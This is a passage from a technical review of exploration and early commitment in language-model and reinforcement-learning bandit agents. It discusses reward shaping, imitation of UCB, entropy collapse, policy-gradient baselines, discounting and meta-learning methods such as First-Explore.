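The mismatch in C could also have pushed the model away from the correct formula. In the example above, UCB with C = 1 picks the neglected arm and the teacher picks the leading one, so a model that used the correct formula with C = 1 would score 0, while one that used the learned formula would score 1. For an arm with two pulls at that point, the bonus is 0.70 under the teacher, 0.74 under the learned formula and 1.40 under the correct formula with C = 1. The model may therefore have changed the logarithm partly because this brought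 its bonuses closer to the teacher's. Chen and colleagues mention a poor choice of constant as another possible cause of bad outcomes that the model attributed to the formula, but they don't test it separately. Training a model with a teacher that uses C = 1 would be a simple test.

Over 50 pulls, the model also loses little by ignoring the total number of pulls, because the teacher's bonus for an arm with two pulls rises only from 0.61 at pull 20 to 0.70 at pull 50. This growth eventually brings UCB back to a neglected arm, but it is hard to learn from such short episodes. That fits the finding that the model and its teacher diverged mainly after pull 50.

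The trained model didn't always follow its own formula either. The formula predicted the model's choices better than UCB did, but the model made arithmetic mistakes. When it departed from the formula, it picked the greedy arm more than 86 percent of the time.

### Supervised training on worked calculations

Chen and colleagues also trained models to reproduce UCB's reasoning as text. Nie and colleagues had similarly fine-tuned language models on UCB's choices in *EVOLvE* (2024). Chen and colleagues generated 32,768 examples from episodes played by UCB, each with a written calculation of every arm's index, a comparison and a final choice. The model learns to predict this text token by token, so if it gets a logarithm wrong, training corrects the logarithm and not the formula.

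Supervised training copied UCB more faithfully than the imitation reward did. Both 7-billion-parameter models agreed with UCB on more than 80 percent of the first 50 pulls, but the supervised model agreed more often. Its greedy frequency was within 0.2 percentage points of UCB's, and it had four suffix failures to UCB's three. It therefore explored about as much as UCB and, like UCB, tended to leave a good arm for a long time. The 3-billion-parameter model also earned as much as UCB after supervised training, but much less when trained with the imitation reward. Chen and colleagues conclude that small models struggle with reinforcement learning itself, even when the reward is immediate.

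Copying UCB more accurately does not help where UCB itself explores too little. Both kinds of imitator matched UCB more often in families with noisier payoffs. Chen and colleagues explain that UCB with C = 0.5 is greedier in those families because its exploration bonus stays the same size while the payoffs vary more.

The supervised models were also more fragile outside their training conditions. In the larger one, calculation errors jumped at pull 51, the first pull beyond the length of a training episode. It failed more seriously when Chen and colleagues trained it on the Bernoulli family, where payoffs are never negative, and tested it on Gaussian bandits. It often made mistakes in sums with negative numbers and then chose an arm other than the one with the highest index it had calculated. With a payoff variance of 3, it chose such an arm 78 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent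 when the average payoffs were 1 lower and 44 percent when they were 1 higher. The model trained on the Bernoulli family with the imitation reward remained robust in Gaussian tests. In a reply that Chen and colleagues print, it correctly adds its bonuses to negative averages.

This gap between reasoning and action can also exist in models that were not trained on bandits. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models and found that 87 percent of their written reasoning was correct. When the reasoning was correct, the models still took the greedy action 64 percent of the time.

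## Do language models commit early without a regret-shaped reward?

Many language models commit early without a regret-shaped reward. Models not trained on bandits often settle on one option within a few pulls, and training on ordinary rewards can also make a model try fewer options. Early commitment is therefore evidence against the regret-shaped reward only if the same model would have committed less without it.

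### Models without bandit training

Schmied and colleagues measured coverage, the share of arms a model has tried at least once. They tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on 64 ten-armed bandits, with the arms described in the prompt as coloured buttons. After 50 pulls, the 2-billion-parameter model had tried 40 percent of the arms, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had tried 65 percent. Coverage stopped rising after about ten pulls and stayed flat when the smallest and largest models played for 100 pulls. When the models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, they tried only about 25 percent of the arms.

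Never trying an arm is a more basic failure than abandoning it too soon. UCB tries all ten arms in its first ten pulls. A model that tries 6.5 of them on average will never try the best arm in about 35 percent of bandits, however well it chooses among the arms it has tried. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, also stopped trying new arms early. But how many arms a model tries depends a lot on how the prompt presents them. When the arms had numbers instead of colours, the share that the largest Gemma model tried rose to almost 90 percent.

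The gap between reasoning and action mentioned earlier comes from a separate test, in which the 27-billion-parameter model had to calculate UCB's index for every arm and then act on the result. The model identified the right arm but took the greedy one in 58 percent of all steps, and it both identified and took the right arm in about 22 percent.

Schmied and colleagues used "greedy" in an unusual sense, to mean choosing the arm with the highest UCB index among those already tried, but not among all arms. UCB gives an untried arm an infinite index, so a choice can be greedy only while some arm is still untried. The model therefore passed over an untried arm in at least 29 of its 50 pulls on average. In those cases, it only had to recognise that an untried arm comes first, without calculating any square roots or logarithms. So the experiment mainly measured a failure to try new arms, and provides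 little evidence about how the model weighs its uncertainty about arms it has already tried. Results were similar when prompts explicitly told the model to prioritise untried arms.

Low coverage can also come from copying frequent actions rather than choosing greedily. Schmied and colleagues took short histories of random play, repeated the last action up to 100 times, and checked which arm each model chose next. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm 96 percent of the time, even though another arm had given higher rewards. The largest model did this only 14 percent of the time and mostly chose greedily. A small model may therefore stay with an arm because its earlier pulls have filled the prompt with that arm's name.

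*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports early commitment in a setting closer to practical use. A model repeatedly passed arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Before each choice, it saw how often it had picked each agent and how well that agent had done. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, with 30 runs of 50 rounds. UCB mostly chose the better agent but kept checking the other. The language models' runs clustered at two extremes, with nearly all questions going either to the better agent or to the worse one.

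Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better peer reliably, since a difference of 0.1 in accuracy reaches twice its standard error only after about 200 questions to each. It is therefore unsurprising if the model ends up preferring the weaker peer, and sending that peer every question loses only five correct answers on average. But a model that sends nearly every question to one peer collects almost no evidence about the other. Qwen2.5-7B behaved very differently in the five-armed test by Chen and colleagues, where the untrained model made the greedy choice in fewer than half of its first 50 pulls, so a model of this size can commit early in one task and not in another.

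In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two arms, X and Y, in 200 runs of 100 trials per condition. When both arms gave a reward with probability 0.25 and the models' replies had the least randomness, the model chose the same arm at least 80 percent of the time in 90 to 97 percent of runs. After a trial with no reward, DeepSeek and Gemini switched arms 3 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 switched 9 percent of the time. The models almost always began with X, and occasional rewards were enough to keep them choosing it.

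Settling on one of two equal arms loses no reward. In the other condition, where X gave a reward with probability 0.75 and Y with 0.25, the models typically earned 73 or 74 rewards, compared with an expected 75 for always choosing X. This result makes the models look better than they are, because they tended to try the better arm first. Raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, didn't produce useful exploration. At the highest temperature, Gemini switched arms after about half of its losses and earned only 50 rewards.

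Wang and colleagues limited each reply to a single token, so the models had no room to reason. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek series with and without reasoning. It separated random exploration from directed exploration, in which an option is chosen because little is known about it. On two-armed bandits with ten rounds, models that reasoned used both kinds about as much as 45 human participants did. On a 300-round task with four arms whose averages drifted over time, the models' directed exploration was less effective than that of 31 human participants, who also had the lowest regret.

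The names of the arms can matter even more than reasoning. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and ran each condition ten times. In the version shown below, each arm always gave the same reward, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. The helpful labels were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" in the correct order, and the misleading labels swapped the first and last. Regret is 0 for always pulling the best arm and 1 for always pulling the worst.

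| Agent | Random strings as labels | Helpful rank labels | Misleading rank labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Qwen3 and Gemini did about as well as UCB when the labels were meaningless, so early commitment isn't universal in language models. With misleading labels, Qwen3 mostly stayed with the worst arm. Gemini largely resisted the rank labels, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation task where the misleading labels drew on world knowledge. Austin and colleagues found that Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to try another arm after a negative payoff than after a positive one. Payoffs in Chen and colleagues' Gaussian family are often negative, which could be one reason their untrained 7-billion-parameter model switched so much, though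 nobody has tested this.

None of these studies used a regret-shaped reward, so such a reward isn't necessary for early commitment. But the studies tested chat models, which developers have usually trained with reinforcement learning on other tasks. The studies therefore can't show whether early commitment comes from the text the models first learned from or from that later training.

### Training on the payoffs themselves

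Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller Gemma models on bandits, using the payoffs themselves, rescaled to a common range, as the reward. A reply without a valid action received a penalty of 5, and a further penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Each round of training used 16 bandits from a pool of 512, with 50 pulls on each, and training lasted 30,000 updates.

The 2-billion-parameter model's coverage of ten arms fell during the first 10,000 updates and then rose, ending 12 percent higher than before training. Schmied and colleagues don't specify whether this is a relative increase or percentage points, but percentage points fit better. Coverage started at 40 percent, and they report about 50 percent after ordinary training in their comparison with training that adds an exploration bonus. A relative increase of 12 percent would give only 45 percent. With twenty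 arms, the gain was 13 percent.

They conclude that training reduces greediness, but a 12-point increase in coverage is about one more arm out of ten. A single extra pull per episode could produce that, even if the model became greedier in the other 49. Their test with repeated actions suggests that something like this happened. For histories with up to ten repetitions, training reduced how often the model copied the most frequent arm, from 70 to 35 percent of choices. Exploratory choices, which were neither frequent nor greedy, rose from 8 to 35 percent. The remaining choices, which were greedy, rose from about 22 to 30 percent.

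This also makes the result easier to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' larger model, which became much greedier with the raw reward. The two papers use different measures. Coverage counts the arms pulled at least once, so pulling the same arm again doesn't change it. Greedy frequency is calculated over all pulls, so trying one more arm barely affects it.

Another possible explanation is that the effect of training depends on how the model behaved beforehand, as also seemed true of Chen and colleagues' two model sizes. Training would make greedy models less greedy and make models that switch too often greedier. Their 3-billion-parameter model offers some support, because it changed in both directions. With the raw reward, it became less greedy in the first 50 pulls, where it had committed too early. In the remaining 250 pulls, where it had switched too often, its greedy frequency rose from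 about 64 to 75 percent.

The Gemma results fit less well. The smallest model started with low coverage, so its coverage should have risen from the beginning, but it fell at first. Schmied and colleagues don't report the 9-billion-parameter model's coverage after training. They mention a comparison in which its regret was higher after training than before, and suggest that training had made it explore more, which lowered its short-term reward. If so, training also increased exploration in a model that already tried more arms than the smallest one.

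There is also a statistical reason to expect this pattern. A model that is greedy 86 percent of the time has little room to become greedier, and one that never has a suffix failure can't have fewer, so almost any change will move such models towards the middle. A better test would train copies of the same model on the same reward, starting from different levels of greediness. Changing the arm labels or the prompt could produce these levels, since both are known to shift how much a model explores.

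### Agents on longer tasks

Language-model agents can also become narrower when they train on an ordinary reward for completing a task. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the bandit experiments, trained small models on two games. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes to their targets, and in FrozenLake, it crosses ice without falling into a hole. They measured the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the chance that at least one of eight attempts does. The table gives both success rates in percent before and after 1,000 steps of standard training.

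| Model | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, eight attempts | FrozenLake, one attempt | FrozenLake, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |

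Chen, Zhu and colleagues write that success over eight attempts "consistently" deteriorates in unfamiliar environments. It did for all four models on FrozenLake, but on Sokoban only the 1.5-billion-parameter model clearly got worse, and two models improved. On Sudoku, three of the four models solved nothing before training. The fourth fell from 11.3 percent over eight attempts to zero, and its single-attempt rate also fell to zero, so it got worse at the task overall. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, the single-attempt and eight-attempt success rates both rose.

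Still, extra attempts helped much less after training. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 31 points on Sokoban from having eight attempts instead of one. Afterwards it gained only about 8 points, because it mostly solved the same puzzles each time.

This narrowing differs from early exploitation in a bandit. A Sokoban board is fully visible, so the agent doesn't have to use moves to find out which option is good. The narrowing instead reduces variety between attempts. This matters during training because an agent that always tries the same failing plan on a puzzle never produces a success that training could reinforce.

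Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to weak grounding, meaning that the model doesn't understand the text describing the environment or how its actions change the environment. They measured how unpredictable that text was to the 1.5-billion-parameter model using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model seems to be choosing from. Perplexity was about 164 for Sokoban boards, although each square can contain only seven things. It was 6 for descriptions in ALFWorld and 12 for those in WebShop.

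Their remedy, SPA, has the model play in the environment before reinforcement learning begins. While playing, the model describes the current state and predicts the next one. The training program then replaces those descriptions with the true states and trains the model on the corrected records with supervised learning. The prompt also gives the coordinates of important objects. After the same reinforcement learning as before, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 59.8 percent of Sokoban puzzles with one attempt and 69.5 percent with eight. On FrozenLake, it reached 70.9 and 75.0 percent. In both environments, all four models had a higher eight-attempt success rate after training than before.

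With SPA, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved many more Sokoban and FrozenLake puzzles, but its attempts were still very alike, so SPA did not fully restore exploration. Seven extra attempts raised its success rate by about 10 points on Sokoban and 4 on FrozenLake, compared with 31 and 32 before any training. Sudoku was an exception, where the model solved 59.6 percent of puzzles in one attempt and 94.9 percent in eight.

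Chen, Zhu and colleagues also gave the model a reward for accurate descriptions and predictions during reinforcement learning, in place of the separate supervised stage. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved only 44.5 percent of Sokoban puzzles in one attempt. They tentatively suggest that the extra reward interfered with the reward for solving the task.

### Falling entropy

Researchers who train language models on mathematics and programming often measure narrowing by entropy, the spread of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens:

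$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. According to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), studies of GRPO-style training consistently report that entropy drops rapidly. Such training usually relies on right-or-wrong rewards, which involve no regret calculation. *R^3* (2026) cites Cui and colleagues (2025) for the claim that the drop comes early in training, limits exploration and makes performance level off too soon.

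*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that stopped exploring as its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If these figures use natural logarithms, the change is like going from a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 95 and 5 percent to one with 99 and 1 percent. This is a single run, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. *STARE* (2026) reports that raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, only delays a fall in entropy.

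Other work disputes that the fall in entropy is inevitable or always harmful. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) cites several recent studies in which performance could improve without a drop in entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) questions entropy as a measure. In a series of training runs with Qwen2.5-3B, the models' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by performance. Entropy can fall because a model makes fewer errors, stops phrasing the same solution in different ways, or loses correct solutions it used to find. Only the last is a loss of useful variety, so the paper reserves the term "harmful collapse" for cases where a model produces fewer distinct correct solutions and also either succeeds less often over many attempts or does worse on unfamiliar problems.

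Entropy is even less informative about exploration within a bandit episode. UCB always makes the same choice for the same summary, so its choices have zero entropy, yet it keeps returning to neglected arms. A model that had learned UCB perfectly would look collapsed by this measure. Conversely, a model can have high entropy because it words its reasoning in many ways before naming the same arm every time.

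## Why can training settle on exploitation even when the reward is right?

A policy in training determines what data it learns from. If an early update makes it stop pulling an arm, that arm's payoffs disappear from the data, and later updates may never correct the mistake. This can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designer wants maximised. A short planning horizon can also discourage exploration under a correct reward, as can having few decisions in which exploring matters.

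### Updates that reinforce the last choice

Action-independent baselines all give the same average update, but they can make individual updates point in different directions. In a bandit where the better arm always pays 1 and the worse arm always pays 0, a baseline of −1 means that the better arm beats the baseline by 2 and the worse arm beats it by 1, so each update makes the arm just pulled more likely. The increase is larger for the better arm, which keeps the average update correct, but a few unlucky pulls of the worse arm make further pulls of it more likely. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a baseline of 2, both arms fall short of the baseline, so each pull makes its own arm less likely, and the policy keeps switching and is slow to settle.

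They studied the problem mainly with natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. Suppose each arm a has a score θ_a, and a higher score means a higher probability π(a). The method then changes only the score of the arm just pulled:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha\,\frac{r - b}{\pi(a)}$$

With a step size α of 1, a baseline of −1 and equal starting probabilities, pulling the worse arm once cuts the better arm's probability from 50 to 12 percent. A second pull cuts it to 4 percent and a third to 1.5 percent. It falls so fast that the policy has about a 41 percent chance of never pulling the better arm.

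Chung and colleagues prove that any fixed negative baseline carries some risk of getting stuck on the worse arm in this bandit, whatever the step size. They also simulated 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1. At the smallest step size, 5 percent of runs got stuck, compared with 14 percent at the middle one and 22 percent at the largest.

A baseline of 0.5 prevents committal behaviour in this bandit. The better arm's reward is above the baseline and the worse arm's is below it, so every update moves the policy towards the better arm, whichever arm it pulled. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 has the same effect. The baseline with the lowest variance also works. It equals the current probability of the worse arm and makes the update the same whichever arm is pulled, so reducing variance does help prevent committal behaviour in this bandit.

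With three arms, training can settle on a suboptimal arm even when the rewards are correct, and the choice of baseline can affect whether it does. Chung and colleagues tested arms whose rewards were always 1, 0.7 and 0, with a starting policy that picked the worst arm 88 percent of the time and the best less than 1 percent. They compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline. Variance depends on the square of the distance from that baseline, so both gave updates with the same variance. With the higher baseline, all fifteen runs ended at the best arm. With the lower one, the policy put nearly all its probability on one arm much sooner, and in some runs that was the arm with reward 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended there.

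The minimum-variance baseline fails because it averages the arms' rewards with weights of 1/π, so rare arms count most. Suppose the policy has come to pick the three arms 5, 94 and 1 percent of the time. The worst arm is the rarest, so it pulls the baseline down to 0.17. The second arm's reward of 0.7 is 0.53 above that, so pulling the arm makes it even more likely. A more common baseline is the policy's own average reward, which is 0.708 here. The second arm's reward is slightly below that, so pulling the arm makes it less likely.

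Chung and colleagues prove that with these rewards, training can settle on a suboptimal arm if it uses the minimum-variance baseline, while a baseline with higher variance leads to the best arm with probability 1. The second baseline can be any number between the two highest rewards, such as 0.85, because then only the best arm's reward exceeds it. A designer would have to know the rewards to choose such a baseline. But the result shows that lower variance can come with a higher risk of settling on the wrong arm, even though neither baseline changes the objective.

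A similar pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms with three goals, where the most valuable goal was in the farthest room. Policies trained with lower baselines became predictable sooner, and the lowest baseline produced a policy that didn't reach any goal in the time allowed. Higher baselines gave better returns, but those policies stayed somewhat random and never became fully optimal. The experiment used exact values for every action, so the only randomness in the updates came from which states and actions the policy sampled.

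### How fast a policy may become certain

A policy must eventually commit to something if it is to exploit what it has learned, so the question is how quickly it can do so safely. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) introduced a measure called the committal rate. Imagine that by chance the policy pulls the same arm a at every step. The committal rate measures how fast the probability of all the other arms then shrinks:

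$$\kappa = \sup\Big\{x \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{x}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] < \infty\Big\}$$

The rate is 1 if that probability shrinks like 1/t, 2 if it shrinks like 1/t², and infinite if it shrinks exponentially. The paper proves that a training method can reach the best policy with certainty only if its rate is low on every suboptimal arm.

The dividing line is a decay rate of 1, meaning that the chance of trying another arm shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t pulls of the same arm. Suppose this chance is 1/(t+1). The probability that the policy sticks with the same arm for n pulls after the first is then 1/(n+1), which goes to zero as n grows, so the policy will eventually try another arm. If the chance is 1/(t+1)² instead, there is a 50 percent probability that the policy never tries another arm.

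Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) used this measure in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* to explain why subtracting the policy's average reward helps. Without a baseline, natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate when rewards are positive. Each pull of the same arm adds at least a fixed amount to its score, so the other arms' probability falls exponentially. With the policy's average reward as the baseline, the rate is 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy picks one arm 99 percent of the time, that arm's reward can exceed the average by at most 0.01, so pulling it barely changes its score. The policy still shifts towards the arm, but slowly enough that it is certain to try the others again. When it tries a better arm, the average reward rises above the dominant arm's reward, and the dominant arm starts to lose probability.

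Mei and colleagues prove that the version with the baseline reaches the best arm with probability 1. They also show that the variance of the updates grows without limit as the policy becomes certain, with or without the baseline, so the usual explanation that baselines reduce variance can't be the reason here.

However, training can take very long to reach the best policy. In one simulation with 20 arms, the best arm averaged about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95, and the starting policy picked the second-best 88 percent of the time. The policy stayed near that arm for about 8 million pulls before it moved to the best one. This case was deliberately hard, with payoff noise about 150 times the difference between the two arms. But Chen and colleagues' whole training run had only 1.6 million pulls, and a guarantee of eventual success doesn't mean that a run of fixed length will succeed.

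These proofs cover natural policy gradient on small problems, and Mei and colleagues assume the baseline is exact. Ordinary policy gradient takes smaller steps as the policy becomes certain, and Chung and colleagues prove it converges to the better arm in the two-armed example. In their simulations, though, it could stay near the worse arm for a long time when the baseline was negative. Committal behaviour is probably weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments than in these examples, because PPO limits each update and its critic acts as an approximate average-reward baseline.

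The critic's early errors could affect Chen and colleagues' two bandit rewards differently. The regret-shaped reward is never negative. If the critic's first predictions are near zero, almost every pull earns more than predicted until the critic improves, so training at first reinforces nearly everything the model does. Raw payoffs in the Gaussian family are often negative and would cause less of this. Many PPO implementations also centre the advantages within each batch, which would remove most of the difference. Chen and colleagues don't test for the effect, but recording the critic's errors in the first few dozen steps would show whether it occurred.

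### Short horizons

Suppose one exploratory pull costs 1 on average and, with probability p, finds an arm that pays 1 more than the current favourite on every later pull. Under the discount factor of 0.95 that Chen and colleagues use between pulls, the expected gain is

$$-1 + p\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots) = -1 + 19\,p$$

so exploring pays only if p is above 5.3 percent. Over 300 pulls without discounting, the gain is −1 + 299p, and exploring pays if p is above 0.33 percent. The same pull therefore needs a chance of success about sixteen times as high in training as it would in their 300-pull test.

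When payoffs are noisy, an agent can rarely judge an arm from one pull. If it needs ten pulls and loses 1 on average with each, the gap is even larger.

| Horizon | Chance of success needed, one pull | Chance of success needed, ten pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.95, no fixed end | 5.3% | 67% |
| Discount factor 0.99, no fixed end | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| 50 pulls, no discounting | 2.0% | 25% |
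| 300 pulls, no discounting | 0.33% | 3.4% |

The first row applies to Chen and colleagues' training, even though their episodes stop after 50 pulls, because they add the critic's prediction for one more turn at the last pull. The model therefore gets credit as if the bandit continued. A ten-pull test with a 10 percent chance of success would gain 19 over 300 undiscounted pulls, but would lose 6.8 under their discount factor. A model that learned the training objective perfectly would skip this test, and in a 300-pull evaluation it would seem to have given up too early.

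The discount factor is the same for both bandit rewards, so it can't explain why one reward made the larger model greedier than the other did, though it could contribute to greed under both. It is also a proxy, since the evaluation weights all 300 pulls equally. Designers accept the shorter horizon partly because it reduces variance, but like a shaped reward, a discount factor can also reduce exploration.

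The other factor of 0.95 in Chen and colleagues' credit formula, called λ, can also shorten the horizon, but without changing the objective. With λ = 1, the credit is the discounted sum of the later rewards minus the critic's prediction at the start, so it includes all the noise in the later payoffs. With λ = 0, the credit includes only the next reward and uses the critic's prediction in place of the rewards after it.

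If the critic is accurate, λ doesn't change the average credit, because the critic's prediction rises as soon as a pull reveals something useful. But if the critic hasn't learned that information is valuable and gives every summary the same value, the pull gets credit for later gains only when they arrive, and a gain that comes k pulls later is multiplied by (0.95λ)^k. The table shows the effect on the earlier one-pull example. The noise column assumes payoff noise with a standard deviation of 1 and ignores noise in the critic.

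| λ | Noise in the credit | Chance of success needed, accurate critic | Chance of success needed, critic that ignores information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 5.3% | 31.6% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.3% | Exploring never pays |

A λ of 0.95 reduces the noise by about a quarter but doubles the required chance of success if the critic ignores information. Chen and colleagues' critic was probably between ignoring information and fully accounting for it, and closer to ignoring it early in training.

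The regret-shaped reward contains no payoff noise, only the variation caused by the model's own later choices, so a designer has less reason to lower λ or discount heavily. Chen and colleagues kept λ and the discount factor at 0.95 for both rewards, which made the comparison fair but left this advantage unused. Training with the regret-shaped reward and a discount factor of 0.99 would test whether removing payoff noise makes a longer horizon practical.

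### Rare decisions with late payoffs

Chen and colleagues attribute their trained models' greedy behavior to exploration signals that are sparse in the training data and "easily overwhelmed by frequent exploitation". They say the difficulty of assigning credit over many pulls makes this worse.

The numbers fit the first half of this explanation. Apart from the first pull of each arm, UCB chooses an arm with a lower average than the current best only about 3 times in 50 pulls. In a training batch of 3,200 replies, a model that explored as much as UCB would make about 200 such choices. Most of the other replies would be easy cases, where the arm with the best average is the right choice.

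A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation. An update that makes the model more likely to name the arm with the highest average helps in most replies, but it also makes the model more likely to name that arm in the few replies where another would be better. If the policy had separate parameters for each situation, the few exploratory situations would only take longer to learn.

The models trained to copy UCB help separate the effect of rare exploratory choices from that of delayed reward. The imitation reward removed the delay, yet the larger model still explored less than UCB, so training can produce greedy behavior without delay. The supervised models learned from UCB's own episodes, where exploratory choices were just as rare, and the larger one explored about as much as UCB. Rarity alone is therefore not enough to produce greedy behavior. But supervised training also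 corrected every step of the calculation, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of rarity.

The benefit of exploring is also hard to detect because it is usually zero. In the earlier example, a pull gives up 1 in reward for a chance of finding a better arm. If that chance is 10 percent and the discount factor is 0.95, the pull loses 1 nine times out of ten and gains 18 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.9. This variation alone has a standard deviation of 5.7. With λ = 1, payoff noise has a standard deviation of 3.2, which brings the total to 6.5. It then takes about 210 such pulls for the average gain to reach twice its standard error. Removing the payoff noise would reduce that only to 160.

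By comparison, learning that one arm's payoff will be 1 higher than another's on the next pull takes about 41 pulls with raw payoffs, by the same standard. With a noise-free reward, it takes one pull, if we ignore the variation from later choices. Removing payoff noise therefore speeds up learning to exploit much more than learning to explore. Training on a noise-free reward could make a model greedy early on even if the reward has the same best policy as the raw payoffs.

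This is the most direct argument that a reward designed to reduce variance could cause early exploitation. But if the effect were strong, the regret-shaped reward should have made both of Chen and colleagues' models greedier than the raw reward did, and only the larger one became greedier.

### When exploring costs reward early

The clearest demonstration that training can fail under a correct reward comes from smaller networks. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, argue that agents trained for total reward get stuck when exploring reduces the immediate reward and increases later reward only if the agent reliably uses what it learned.

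One experiment used a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the others has a hidden average drawn from a normal distribution around 0, so about 31 percent of them are better than the first. If we ignore payoff noise, an agent that tries one of these arms, keeps it if it is better and otherwise returns to the first arm gets about 19 more reward over the 100 pulls than an agent that always pulls the first arm. But a network at the start of training makes many mistakes. If it keeps a bad arm or abandons a good one more than about a fifth of the time, trying new arms lowers its total reward. Training then correctly teaches the network to avoid new arms, so it never learns to use the information they provide.

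Norman and Clune trained five networks on this bandit with RL², the method of Duan and colleagues. Four of the five learned to pull only the first arm and collected a reward of exactly 50. When Norman and Clune lowered the first arm's reward to 0, so that trying other arms no longer reduced reward on average, RL² collected 117.9, more than twice as much.

In the second test, the agent searches a grid for eight hidden objects and has ten episodes to use what it finds. When the objects are worth between −4 and 2, visiting an unknown one gives an average reward of −1, and the agent has to return to the good ones more than three times to make up for the loss. When they are worth between 0 and 2, exploring never reduces the agent's reward. The table also includes VariBAD and HyperX, two later methods that train for total reward. HyperX adds a novelty bonus that fades out during training.

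| Agent | Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | Bandit, first arm pays 0 | Grid, exploring is costly | Grid, exploring is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| VariBAD | not reported | not reported | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| HyperX | not reported | not reported | −0.2 | 7.5 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 | not tested | not tested |

In the version of the grid that penalized exploration, RL² and VariBAD agents learned to stay almost still. Longer training didn't help them, because they had already converged. In a third test, a maze where most goals were traps, they learned to spin on the spot and earned 0 reward in every run. First-Explore averaged 0.47 out of a possible 0.64.

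First-Explore avoids settling on exploitation by training separate policies to explore and exploit. The exploit policy learns to earn as much as possible in a single episode, using what earlier episodes revealed. Training ignores the explore policy's own reward and reinforces an exploratory episode only if the exploit policy then beats its best result so far. A poor exploit policy therefore no longer makes exploring look harmful, and the credit for exploring arrives one episode later instead of many. After training, Norman and Clune try different numbers of exploratory episodes before switching to the exploit policy, and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

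The method scores each exploratory episode only by how well the next attempt to exploit does, so it can miss explorations that are useful in combination. Because the explore policy isn't penalized for its own losses, it could also be dangerous outside a simulation. Norman and Clune give the example of a kitchen robot that tries out harmful mistakes while learning a recipe.

It's unclear how far their result applies to language models. Their networks started from random weights, with no ability to exploit, while a language model can already compare averages before any bandit training. Chen and colleagues' bandits also have no sure arm known to be good from the start. The trap seems more likely for their 3-billion-parameter model, which chose poorly before training. But training on payoffs made that model explore more at first, the opposite of what the trap would produce.

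### When a greedy objective is enough

Rentschler and Roberts reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They tested their three conditions for exploration (a recurring environment, memory and credit for distant rewards) by removing them one at a time.

The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model fine-tuned to predict the value of each action from a record of past actions and rewards. It always took the action with the highest prediction. In the main test, it played three-armed bandits whose average rewards stayed fixed for a random number of pulls, with a mean of 30. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is play with perfect knowledge.

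| Average pulls before the arms change | Trained model | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
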